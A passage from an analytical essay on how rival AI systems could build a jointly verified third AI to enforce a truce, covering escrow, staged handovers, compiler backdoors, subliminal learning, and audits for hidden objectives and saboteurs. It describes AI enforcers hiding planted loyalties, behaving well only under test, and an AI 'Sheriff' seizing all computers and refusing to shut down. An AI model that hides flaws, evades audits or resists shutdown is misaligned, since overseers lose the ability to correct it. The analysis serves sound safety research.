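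When the models discussed the questions, their accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any single model, because models that were wrong but confident talked others out of correct answers. Kota's most useful result may be that when all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. A and B could leave those questions to the models and send the rest to someone else.

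Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher. But neither study tested a judge that one side was trying to mislead, which is the situation A and B would face. The judge model in CT-Bench made few errors, but it could read the whole negotiation and nobody had trained the players to fool it.

The escrow formula requires (q − f)d to be above 1, where q and f are now the judge's chances of condemning a cheat and an honest party. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, any deposit above 1.25 works. If A is persuasive enough to lower q to 0.3, the deposit has to be above 5. If q falls to 0.2, no deposit makes the truce worth signing for an honest party. The judge's average accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to q, because A will put its effort into the one case where it has cheated. Kota's debates suggest that confidence alone can sway a model, even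 when nobody is trying to deceive it.

### No list of conditions covers everything

Even a reporter who knew every fact and couldn't be bribed couldn't always tell whether a vaguely worded deal had been broken. Suppose A and B agreed on "no attacks for a month". That wording doesn't settle whether A breaks the deal if it looks for weaknesses in B's public servers but doesn't use them, if it sells its attack software to C, which uses it on B, or if a copy that A has lost control of attacks B by itself.

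A and B could write a rule for each case, but a ruling might depend on many details. Twenty yes-or-no details give over a million combinations, and 30 give over a billion. One rule can cover many combinations, but only if A and B thought of the detail that turns out to matter. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some cases open, as practically all contracts do. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it matters who has the right to decide those open cases.

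Polymarket's questions are usually a sentence long with a few paragraphs of rules, and people still find gaps in them. One contract was on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May but didn't disclose it until 1 June. The contract, which had drawn more than $60 million in trading, didn't make clear whether the sale or its confirmation had to happen by the deadline. Polymarket told voters that later confirmation didn't count, and the voters ruled "no".

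Two weeks later, users were arguing over whether a memorandum between the United States and Iran was a "permanent peace deal". The memorandum included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme open to negotiation. More than 99% of the votes cast by 17 June were for "yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). That day, Trump said the US might go back to bombing if he didn't like the deal.

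Careful drafting closes the gaps people already know about. After a dispute over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit, the rules for a bet on whether Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug included a paragraph defining a hug. Polymarket can also add notes to a contract while betting is open, but *SoK* points out that such notes may change the terms for people who have already bet.

Another approach is to accept only questions that need no interpretation. Since May 2026, the exchange Hyperliquid has settled bets automatically from data sources named in advance, without any vote. That works for bets on prices, and A and B could use it for payments and perhaps for power readings, but no data feed shows whether selling attack software to C counts as an attack on B.

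This is the main argument for an enforcer that can reason. It could recognize that A and B made the deal to stop spending computing power on fighting each other, and conclude that arming C defeats that purpose. A fixed program would return A's deposit because nobody had written a rule about C. But an enforcer that can interpret the deal could also decide that B broke the truce by repairing its own defences. A and B can limit the damage by capping the penalties it may impose, though they can't list in advance every ruling it should make. Each would want to know how the enforcer reasons before giving it the job, and would reject one that the other had built alone.

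## Building a third AI together

If neither A nor B would accept an enforcer that the other built alone, they can build one together, with each watching every step. The idea grew out of an email that Dai sent to a mailing list about advanced AI in July 2008. Dai compared two ways for companies to cooperate, trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep its managers and staff working for the company instead of for themselves.

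Two AIs could also avoid that last cost by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, checking during construction that it does, and handing it everything they own. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single one. Dai also noted a weakness in the argument, which seems to treat an intelligence as something that simply pursues a goal as effectively as it can, a view Dai had criticised before.

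Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same list, proposed a way for one AI, A, to prove to another, B, what program it runs. A agrees to be replaced by a new AI, A′. A and B both monitor the construction of A′ and check that it runs the program A promised to run. A then gives A′ all its resources and shuts down. In 2009, Dai pointed out that B could also give its resources to A′ and shut down, and named the technique "secure joint construction". The joint machine would enforce agreements as a court does, but without a trusted outsider. The joint-machine theorem of Kalai and colleagues describes which deals such a machine could enforce.

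### Why start from scratch

Suppose A sends B a program and says that A's computers run it. B can read the program but doesn't know whether those computers run it, whether they will still run it tomorrow, or whether A has more computers elsewhere. Random inspections wouldn't be enough, because A could build a backdoor from parts that each look harmless. B would have to examine the whole system at once, and A has a good reason to refuse, since B would also learn where A is weak.

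B can watch the new AI being built from the first component onwards, so B misses none of its history. The two parties can also choose a design that is easy to check. Each only has to understand the new AI, so their own workings can stay secret. Even humans, who can't show anyone their source code, could in principle use this method.

Checking a new AI may still be very hard. Each party has to catch any flaws the other hides in the design, and Dai acknowledged in 2009 that the proposal assumed the necessary technology. Distance is another obstacle, because if B's machines were on another planet, B would first need to get something it trusted to the building site.

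### From specification to start

The procedure has five steps:

1. A and B bargain over a specification, which sets out what the enforcer should do and what it must never do. They exchange proposals until both accept the same text.
2. They build the enforcer at a site that both watch, each with its own instruments.
3. They test it on invented disputes.
4. They transfer the agreed resources to it.
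5. The enforcer takes up its powers. A limited version has to run before this, to count what each party has transferred.

If A and B just specify a weighted average of their goals, one of them can end up with nothing. Suppose they pool machines that provide 100 hours of computing a day, and each hour is worth 1 point to whoever gets it. If they agree on weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, an hour adds 0.6 to the enforcer's total when it goes to A and 0.4 when it goes to B, so the enforcer gives A all 100 hours.

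The result is less extreme if each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If x hours are worth √x points, the same weights give A about 69 hours and B about 31. In the original case, A and B could write a 60–40 split into the specification, or draw lots so that A has a 60% chance of getting everything. By 2009, Dai no longer thought averaging was the best way to set the terms, because each AI has to get enough from the merger to want to join.

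*If you can't trust then verify* describes the Glass Perimeter, a design for a watched data centre that may be the closest modern parallel to the building site. The design lets an adversary of the data centre's owner confirm that the computers do what the owner claims. An optical splitter sends a copy of every output file leaving the building to the adversary's computer, which calculates the file's hash. The design is at an early stage, but according to the post most of the remaining work is engineering with existing technology. At a joint site, A and B would both need instruments like this, because each is the other's adversary.

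A and B can test the enforcer on the awkward cases from their truce, such as A selling attack software to C. If a ruling surprises either of them, they go back to the specification. But the tests cover only cases that someone thought of, and an enforcer that can tell a test from a real dispute might behave well only in tests.

### Who hands over first

Suppose A transfers its machines and B doesn't. If the enforcer cooperated anyway, B could attack it and get 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, leaving A's side with 0. Each AI would therefore wait for the other to transfer first.

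Dai's answer was to give the enforcer a fallback. If only one of the two AIs transfers, the enforcer acts exactly as that AI would have acted. It carries out the deal only if both transfer.

With the usual payoffs, this protects a party that transfers alone, just as Tennenholtz's mediator protects one that delegates alone. If B keeps its machines and defects, A gets 1 point, the same as if A had kept its own. So neither party loses anything by going first.

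But it is hard to make the enforcer act exactly as A would, because A's best defence may depend on secrets and B can read everything that goes into the enforcer. Suppose that without those secrets the enforcer gets A only 0.8 points in a fight, while A gets 1 by holding back, whatever B does. If B transfers with probability p, A can expect 2p + 0.8(1 − p) from transferring, which is more than 1 only if p is above 1/6. So a small weakness in the fallback means A needs some confidence that B will transfer.

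The enforcer could instead return A's machines if B hasn't transferred its own by a deadline. It wouldn't need A's secrets for that, but A would be weaker until the machines came back, and B could attack in the meantime. A could reduce the risk by handing over its defensive machines last.

### What a party might hold back

Another early objection was that both parties have to shut down at the same time, and each could gain by staying on after the other has gone. The fallback mostly answers this, because once the enforcer owns the machines that A and B run on, it can switch them off in any order. But it can't switch off a copy of B on machines that B never handed over.

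Suppose A and B have 100 machines each, and fighting would waste half of them, leaving each with 50 to use. Under the deal, the enforcer puts all 200 to work and gives each party half the output. If B secretly keeps 20 machines, the enforcer has 180 and each party gets the output of 90. A hidden copy of B runs the other 20, so 110 machines serve B's goals and 90 serve A's. A still does better than it would by fighting, but B has a reason to cheat.

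The enforcer can remove that reason for hiding machines by paying each party in proportion to what it transferred. B then gets the output of 80 machines from the enforcer and 20 from its hidden copy, the same 100 it would get by being honest. However, B might also hide machines to attack an enforcer that has dropped its defences. The enforcer would therefore have to keep some, though far fewer than A and B needed against each other's full strength.

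People and programs that take orders from B can cause the same problem. If they keep obeying B instead of the enforcer, B hasn't handed over its power, even if the ledger shows that it has.

Transfers are better at exposing a party that exaggerates its strength. During the bargaining, B could claim to have 150 machines and demand a larger share. When the transfer was due, the enforcer would find only 100. A and B could agree in advance that the fallback applies in that case.

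Some resources can't be split up, and some may be lost if they change owner. For example, B might have a permit to run a power plant, or favours that outside groups owe to B personally. B would have to arrange with those outsiders beforehand for the enforcer to take its place, which could reveal the deal.

### Handing over in slices

A and B could transfer their machines openly, in batches of ten. If B never matches A's first batch, the enforcer returns it. After that, the batches already transferred serve as deposits. When the last batch is due, the enforcer holds 90 of B's machines, so if B keeps the last ten, it can cut B's share of the output by more than ten machines' worth. This avoids the last-hour problem in the trade of machine hours.

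Transferring the machines in slices is useful when A doesn't know whether the fallback works, because A could discover a flaw after losing only ten machines instead of 100. Slices wouldn't help if A already knew, since it could safely transfer everything at once if the fallback worked and would risk losing every slice if it didn't.

If strength depends only on the number of machines, either party could still defeat the enforcer after three rounds, when it has 60 machines and each party has 70. After four rounds, the enforcer has 80 and each party has 60, so neither could defeat it alone. After five, it has 100, as many as both parties combined, and after six they could not defeat it even together. A and B should therefore do their most serious testing before the sixth round.

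### How much to hand over

A and B could give the enforcer everything, as in Dai's merger, but they could also give it just a large enough stake to punish a cheat, or only the right to judge disputes.

| What the enforcer gets | Main cost | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | A and B cease to exist and can't correct a mistake | Almost any deal about the resources they transferred |
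| A stake | A and B give up control of part of their resources | Deals in which the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating |
| The right to judge | A and B bear the risk of bad rulings | Only rulings that someone else will carry out |

A full merger prevents cheating most thoroughly, because no separate party is left to cheat. An AI that only wants theorems proved might not mind ceasing to exist if the merged AI proves enough of them. An AI that wants to survive for its own sake would need a different deal.

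Human control is another obstacle. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later argued that if humans can shut down or modify an AI and its successors, it seemingly can't merge with an AI that humans don't control in the same way. If A's owners could rewrite the enforcer, B would be giving them control of its machines. Developers who keep their AIs under human control might therefore leave them less able to make deals, and less competitive.

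Dai made this argument alongside a reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had suggested that people could live securely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai replied that AIs that can merge won't need laws among themselves. This objection is strong if the AIs merge completely. AIs that hand over only a stake would still need rules, though those rules might not protect anyone else.

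The share of resources each party must hand over depends on how many parties join. Suppose n equally strong parties each hand over a share s. The enforcer then has ns, and a party that cheats has 1 − s left. The enforcer is stronger if ns is greater than 1 − s, so s must be above 1/(n + 1). With two parties, each must hand over more than a third. With 20, just under 5% each is enough, but if five of them might cheat together, each must hand over more than 20%.

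An enforcer that can overpower a cheat can take back what the cheat seized, which an ordinary escrow holder can't do. That makes a stake useful even when the gain from cheating is far larger than any deposit. But the enforcer has to act before the cheat can use its gains.

An enforcer with only the right to judge could still report a cheater to a smart contract that holds deposits. A small judge could also help A and B reach a deal. For example, A might demand a larger share because it knows of a flaw in B's defences that would let it win a fight. If A proves this by showing B the flaw, B can repair it. To avoid this, they could build a judge that examines A's evidence, reports only whether the flaw is real, and then deletes itself. B would commit beforehand to giving A more if it is. A would still have to tell B that a flaw exists, and the procedure fails if the flaw lets A corrupt the judge.

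### Dividing the work between several programs

*Trustworthy Computing*, part of a 2018 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes splitting the enforcer's job so that no single program needs all the powers. It imagines a group of about 20 AIs that have agreed not to improve themselves as fast as they can, and gives them four kinds of program:

- The Gateway decides which programs may run on the group's computers. It follows a fixed formula, so it doesn't need to be clever.
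- Each Monitor can read the inner workings of one AI and checks that the AI still meets the agreed standards.
- The Watcher looks for AI activity on computers outside the Gateway's control.
- The Sheriff investigates when a Monitor or the Watcher raises an alarm. It proposes a response, which the members confirm before the Sheriff carries it out.

Joining the group works much like Freeman's rebuilding. When A wants to join, everyone, including A, reads the code of a new Monitor, which has a fixed budget of computing time and number of days to run. If they all approve, each sends the Gateway a signed message with the Monitor's hash, and the Gateway starts the Monitor. A then writes a transparent version of itself that follows the rules. The Monitor checks this version, and the Gateway launches it.

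Shortly before the Monitor's time is up, a more capable one takes over. This gives A a continuous record of good behaviour, and no Monitor stays in place long enough to fall far behind A. The Watcher has to improve as well, so the members give it pieces of their own older code and test the result before use, rather than letting it improve itself. They could also run several Watchers built from different pieces, which should make it less likely that all of them share a flaw.

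The division protects the members only if the Gateway really controls the computers. A flaw in the Gateway would affect everything else, though a program that follows a fixed formula is much easier to check than an AI.

The post describes the Sheriff as the hardest part. To stop an AI that improves itself without limit, the Sheriff has to improve even faster, and the other members may no longer understand it by the time it wins. It could then persuade humans to give it all the computers and destroy every other AI. The post argues that a Sheriff is still easier to design than an AI that people would trust to run the world forever, since it has one short task and only needs to get far enough ahead to finish it. This seems right about the difficulty of specifying the task, but it doesn't explain why a Sheriff that nobody can understand or overpower would switch itself off afterwards.

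### Making each side's own agents obey

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way for states to bind themselves without any third AI. Each state would design its AI agents to follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, for example, the agents would refuse an order to carry one out. Neither state would have to hand over any resources, so it wouldn't matter who went first.

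States would still have to agree on what the treaty means. The agents could apply international law's ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, or the states could write special rules and set up a tribunal. The paper also recommends treating the agents' actions as the state's own under international law, so that a state can't disown them.

The scheme is meant to address known problems with AI treaties, including inspections that would reveal secrets and agents that look for loopholes. But each state would still need evidence that the other state's agents follow the treaty and that it has no other agents that don't follow it. An agent that refuses to take part in a breach also doesn't punish whoever ordered it, and the state could give the job to a human or an older system instead.

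For A and B, the equivalent would be for each to change itself so that it couldn't break the truce. B would then have to check A, an existing system with a past that B didn't see. Building a third AI together avoids this problem. In a 2008 email, Dai considered a similar idea, in which minds that can't merge all adopt a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai asked who the third party would be once only two groups were left.

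### Changing the deal and ending it

Circumstances will change after the enforcer starts work. A and B might discover a kind of attack that didn't exist when they wrote the specification, or a new AI might threaten both of them. They could instruct the enforcer to ask them both about any case the specification doesn't cover, and to decide on its own only if they disagree.

They could also allow amendments that both of them sign, but A could threaten B until B agreed to weaken the truce. A one-month waiting period, during which either party could withdraw its signature, would give B time to find help, but it wouldn't stop a threat that lasted longer. After a full merger, neither party remains to sign anything, so the merged AI needs its own rule for changing its goals, or a rule against changing them.

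A party may also outgrow the enforcer. If 20 parties with 100 machines each hand over five, the enforcer has 100 and each party keeps 95. If one party, A, then improves its software so that each machine does 10% more work, its 95 machines do the work of 104.5, and A can beat the enforcer without help. If the other 19 parties each lend the enforcer a tenth of their remaining machines, the enforcer has about 280, and A's machines would have to become almost three times as productive to match it.

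Emergency loans to the enforcer can't offset every discovery. *Trustworthy Computing* considers an AI that suddenly becomes a thousand times more efficient, so that its 95 machines do the work of 95,000. The enforcer would have only about 1,725 machines if everyone else lent it 90% of what they had left. The post concludes that the group could then rely on the Sheriff only if the Gateway controlled something the AI needed.

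A party that has grown stronger will probably want better terms. The enforcer could raise that party's share to keep it from leaving. But if shares rise with fighting strength, every party has a reason to spend more on weapons, which is the waste that A and B wanted to avoid.

If the enforcer ends the deal by returning both stakes on a date known in advance, A and B can prepare to attack each other the next day. To avoid this, they could renew the deal well before it expires, as the group does with its Monitors, or let a random draw decide when it ends. The longer an enforcer runs, the more its understanding of its goals may drift from what its makers intended, so a series of short-lived enforcers seems safer than a permanent one. But a time limit does little good if the enforcer controls the computers it runs on and refuses to shut down. A separate Gateway could enforce the limit by cutting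 off its computing time.

### What if nobody can read the code?

Dai and Freeman pictured AIs as programs that other AIs could read. Marcellino objects in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that a superintelligence will probably be a neural network, which is poorly suited to mathematical proof. A network can consist of a few hundred lines of code and billions of numbers set by training. B could watch the whole training process and know which numbers went into the enforcer, and still not know how it would rule if A armed C.

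A reply to Marcellino suggests that superintelligences may no longer be built like this once AIs have been designing better AIs for a while. That is possible, but A and B can't count on it.

A better reply is that A and B, even if they are neural networks themselves, could write a simpler representative that isn't one and that both can understand. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about verifying code that AI writes, the physicist Max Tegmark compares the AI to a scientist who works out how to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the method as code and verify that, rather than put the scientist at the controls. *Constructability* goes further and proposes that language models write whole AIs in plain, readable code, though it concedes that this may require better models.

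In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification, the mathematical proof that code matches its specification, common in software engineering. If A and B can verify code with little effort, they can prove that an enforcer counts transfers correctly or never releases a stake without both signatures.

A could still send an honest representative that doesn't know A plans to break the deal. B would find nothing wrong with the representative, however carefully B inspected it. This matters if the representative only negotiates, but much less if it holds A's machines, because A would no longer control them, whatever it secretly intended.

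Judgement is the harder problem, because plain code can count machines, but nobody has shown that it can decide whether selling software to C breaks a truce. A and B could let a neural network judge such cases and give a small, proven program control over the stakes. The program might take at most 30 machines from a party per ruling, never transfer any to the judge, and return everything on a fixed date unless both parties renewed the deal. B could then lose 30 machines to a corrupt ruling instead of its whole stake. But a ruling against A for cheating would also take at most 30 machines, so A could still gain by cheating if it expected to win more than that.

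## Checking that the enforcer is what both sides agreed to build

A and B each face three risks in handing machines to an enforcer they built together. The other party may have secretly biased the design in its own favor. The specification may be flawed, so that even an enforcer that follows it exactly does something neither party wanted. And if the enforcer is a neural network, training may have produced something neither party intended.

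This last problem can arise even if nobody cheats. For example, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it became misaligned in ways unrelated to code. AIs may have the same trouble training their successors. If A can't train a more capable AI that keeps A's goals, it probably can't train an enforcer that keeps to a deal, and B may be no better at it.

Suppose the enforcer turns out as intended with probability r, in which case each party gets 2 points, the usual payoff for a deal that holds. Fighting gives each party 1 point. If a faulty enforcer leaves both with nothing, the deal is better than fighting only if r is above 1/2. If a faulty enforcer makes each party lose 5 points, r has to be above 6/7, or about 86%. Both parties lose from such faults, so they have good reason to look for them together and share what they find. But if one party has hidden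 a preference in the enforcer, that party wants the search to fail.

### Clean code from a corrupt tool

Suppose the enforcer is an ordinary program and B has read every line of its source code. Before the enforcer runs, another program, called a compiler, translates that code into machine instructions, and A may have supplied the compiler.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed what a corrupt compiler can do. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the trick in three steps:

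1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's own source code would have noticed this.
2. He made the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself.
3. He translated the altered compiler once and then deleted both changes from its source code.

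The source code of the compiler and the login program now looked clean, but every new compiler built with the old one was still corrupt. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick works in other tools, and even in the instructions built into a chip, and is harder to detect at lower levels.

A and B can start by making sure that they get the same program. A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have worked towards reproducible builds so that users needn't trust the machine that built their software. A and B could each build the enforcer on their own computers and compare hashes. But the hashes will also match if both use the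 same corrupt compiler and get the same corrupt enforcer.

David Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a remedy. To use it, B needs the source code of A's compiler and a second compiler that did not come from A.

1. B translates the source code of A's compiler with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler, P.
2. B uses P to translate the same source code again. The result is another compiler, Q.
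3. B compares Q, bit by bit, with the compiler that A supplied.

P won't match A's compiler, because two compilers rarely turn the same source code into the same machine instructions. But P should do what the source code describes, so Q should be identical to the file an honest copy of A's compiler would produce from its own source. If Q differs from what A supplied, something is wrong. The second compiler can have flaws too, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The build must also be reproducible, since otherwise Q could differ for harmless reasons.

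These checks show that the running program matches its source code, but the source code may contain a deliberately hidden flaw. Programmers in the Underhanded C Contest competed to write code that looked innocent but did something malicious, often through a bug that could pass for an honest mistake. B can't tell whether a bug is deliberate by guessing at A's motives, so it has to look for every bug.

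### What a proof covers

A machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of bugs at once, and B doesn't have to trust whoever found it.

Finding such proofs used to take people years, but AI has made it much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents had finished it in 24 days, exposing mostly minor errors in the published arguments. An enforcer that only counts transfers and releases stakes would probably need much shorter proofs, so the effort of proving things about it is unlikely to stop A and B.

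Choosing what to prove is harder. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, but A and B have to write their own theorem about what the program should do. If they only require a proof that the program never releases a stake without both signatures, a program that never releases anything would pass. They could also require it to release a stake within a day of receiving both signatures, but a program that sends A's stake to B would still pass, and so would one that accepts signatures made with a stolen key.

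A proof protects B only against failures that someone thought to rule out, and only if the compiler and the chip behave as the proof assumes. Within those limits, it is the strongest check either party has.

### Training data with hidden preferences

If the enforcer has to interpret the deal, A and B may have to use a neural network. B then has to check the training data, the training run and the finished network.

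Reading the enforcer's training data isn't enough to check what it learned. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and trained a student on them. The student, which had started as the same model as the teacher, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, though it had never seen the instruction about owls.

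Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that misalignment can spread in the same way. They also describe Cloud and colleagues' proof that, if a teacher and student model start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

How much this matters in practice depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained an adapter, a small add-on to the network, but not when they retrained the whole network. The effect also tended to vanish if the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. They concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to be a reliable channel.

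*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrects part of this account. The researchers trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. But full retraining could also pass on the preference, given far more data. An enforcer would probably need a lot of training data, so B shouldn't count on full retraining for protection.

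If A supplies the training data and the enforcer starts from the same base model as A, the enforcer may lean towards A, even if B has read every line of the data. A may not have intended this or even know about it. The effect is strongest when the teacher (here, A) and the student (the enforcer) share a base model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. A and B should therefore build the enforcer from a model that neither of them descends from. They could also supply half the data each, but the two influences might not cancel out.

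B can also search the data for a preference without knowing what it is. Egan and colleagues have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, and train a separate copy of the same model on each. Each task changes its copy differently, but the teacher's preference should change all of them in much the same way. The researchers estimate this common change and exaggerate it in another copy, which then brings up, say, owls in answers about other subjects. They can also subtract the change to remove the preference.

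The method recovered animal preferences in tests with seven kinds of task. But it always finds some common change, whether or not a hidden preference exists, so someone still has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the preference isn't part of the skill the data teaches. That assumption is reasonable for a love of owls, but a bias towards A would affect the same rulings the enforcer is learning to make.

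### Repeating the training run

A and B could each run the whole training process on their own machines and compare hashes of the resulting networks. This works only if the same inputs give the same network every time. Hatta lists what has to match, including the code, data, settings, supporting software, hardware, and the random numbers in the order the run used them. Results can differ between types of chip, or even between versions of the same software.

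Exact repetition is possible, though. Hatta cites Chen and colleagues, who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and a team that extended the approach to reinforcement learning for language models. But exact repetition can slow a model down. When the company Thinking Machines Lab made a language model give identical answers every time, the model processed about 60% less text per second. Another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

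If B can't repeat a whole training run, it can repeat a sample. Suppose A trains the network and saves it regularly, which divides the run into 100 stretches, and B repeats ten of them chosen at random. If A interfered with ten stretches, B has about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them, but if A interfered with only one, the chance is 10%. The sample has to be secret until A has finished, or A could interfere only with stretches that B won't repeat.

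Neither party should choose the run's random numbers alone, because that party could try many sets and keep the network it liked best. The parties can instead draw the numbers jointly, as Kalai and colleagues describe.

A matching run shows that the network came from the agreed recipe, but not that the recipe works, so training may still have produced something neither party intended. The network may also change later if the enforcer keeps learning or improves itself. Hatta treats it as an open research problem to keep a system verifiable as it changes itself. Until someone solves it, A and B would be safer with an enforcer that can't change itself.

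### Auditing the finished network

Researchers plant hidden goals in models to test how well people and AIs can find them. In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a secret objective, and other teams try to identify it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind audit in which three of four teams found the planted objective.

AI auditors initially did worse. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI investigator solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools searched the training data and read the network's internal activity, and B could use both at a joint site.

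*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses, and any correct guess counted as a success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the models and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which tried many varied prompts. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so current models would probably find more, but a rival as capable as those models might also hide more.

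Anthropic tested its procedure on models that had learned to sabotage the company's work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human researcher two hours and an automated auditor to work out which of five models were saboteurs. The researcher correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence was in single conversations among thousands and got lost. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier test than A and B would face.

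A and B know what kind of bias to look for, so they could run every invented dispute twice, with the parties' names swapped, and see whether the ruling changes. But in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), questioning rarely exposed a planted loyalty even when the auditors knew whom it favoured, although checking the training data worked better. Some hidden behaviour may escape any test that A and B can devise.

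An enforcer may notice when someone is testing it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily audit conversations can be told apart from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, which still left most of the conversations recognisable. To do much better, A and B would have to stage disputes over their real machines, with real records.

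Partial retraining may reveal hidden behaviours that questioning misses. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compared five models that each had a hidden behaviour with five clean ones. Ten kinds of questioning failed to tell the two groups apart. The researchers then trained the models on blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only about 5% of their parameters change. The models that already had the behaviour were quicker to learn to show it than the clean ones.

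B could train one copy of the enforcer on blatant examples of favouring A and another on examples of favouring B. If the first copy learned much faster, B would have reason to be suspicious. Kane and colleagues haven't yet tested the method in a realistic audit.

Audits also raise false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read 50 answers from a model with no planted quirk. It concluded that the model had none only 8% of the time under one set of instructions, and about half the time under two others. It often reported something vague, such as a goal of keeping users engaged. If B used an auditor like this, it would reject many sound enforcers, and A could not tell whether B's complaints were sincere.

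### When one party is much cleverer

These checks are all less useful to B if A is much more capable, because A can hide flaws that B can't find. Suppose A gains G if B misses a hidden flaw, and loses D, including a deposit and the value of the failed deal, if B finds it. If B finds the flaw with probability h, A expects to gain by hiding it whenever (1 − h)G is more than hD.

With h at 90%, a penalty above one ninth of the prize G is enough to deter A. If B did no better than the investigator on the hardest AuditBench models, h would be about 22%, and the penalty would have to be 3.5 times G. A penalty that large is impossible if the prize is most of the world's computers. The penalty also has to apply to innocent mistakes, since A would claim that any flaw was an innocent mistake.

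B can improve its position by insisting on checks that need little skill. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so B can leave the proving to A and run the checker itself. B can also refuse any part of the design that it doesn't understand. This gives A a reason to keep the enforcer simple, because the deal needs B's consent.

This favours using a small program in plain code for as much of the work as possible, and a network only where the deal needs judgement. If B is too weak to check even the program, it would do better to hand over very little.

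### Two enforcers that must agree

A and B could build two enforcers from separate designs and allow a punishment only if both order it. Suppose each enforcer wrongly orders punishment for 10% of honest parties and misses 10% of cheats. If their errors are independent, both order punishment for only 1% of honest parties.

The errors may share a cause, though, such as a flaw in a base model that both enforcers started from. If a shared cause produces half of each enforcer's errors, both condemn an honest party 5.3% of the time, with 5% due to the shared cause and the rest due to separate errors that coincide.

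| | One enforcer | Two, independent errors | Two, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest party punished** | 10% | 1% | 5.3% |
| **Cheat escapes** | 10% | 19% | 14.7% |
| **Deposit needed to deter cheating** | above 1.25 | above 1.25 | above 1.25 |
| **Honest party's average loss from a deposit of 1.25** | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.066 |

The required deposit is the same in every column because the second enforcer protects cheats exactly as much as it protects honest parties. Honest parties do lose much less with a second enforcer, provided that the two enforcers' errors are independent. Independence is hard to arrange. The AI judges in Kota's tests tended to get the same questions wrong, and any two enforcers for the same deal follow the same specification, including its mistakes.

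Having A build one enforcer and B the other would also be a mistake. A's enforcer could refuse every punishment of A, and then no deposit would deter A from cheating. Both parties need to check both enforcers, or leave the work to teams that neither controls.

### Drawing one candidate at random

A and B could instead build ten candidates, draw one at random to become the enforcer, and take the other nine apart. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose. It lets B use tests that would ruin a working enforcer, and A can't know in advance which candidate will be drawn.

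Suppose one of ten candidates is drawn at random for use and B tests the other nine, but B's tests find a flaw in a bad candidate only 22% of the time. If A corrupts all ten, B has about a 90% chance of finding at least one flaw. If A corrupts only one, there is a 10% chance that it is drawn and about a 20% chance that B tests it and finds the flaw. The penalty needed to deter A falls from 3.5 times the prize with a single candidate to about half the prize with ten.

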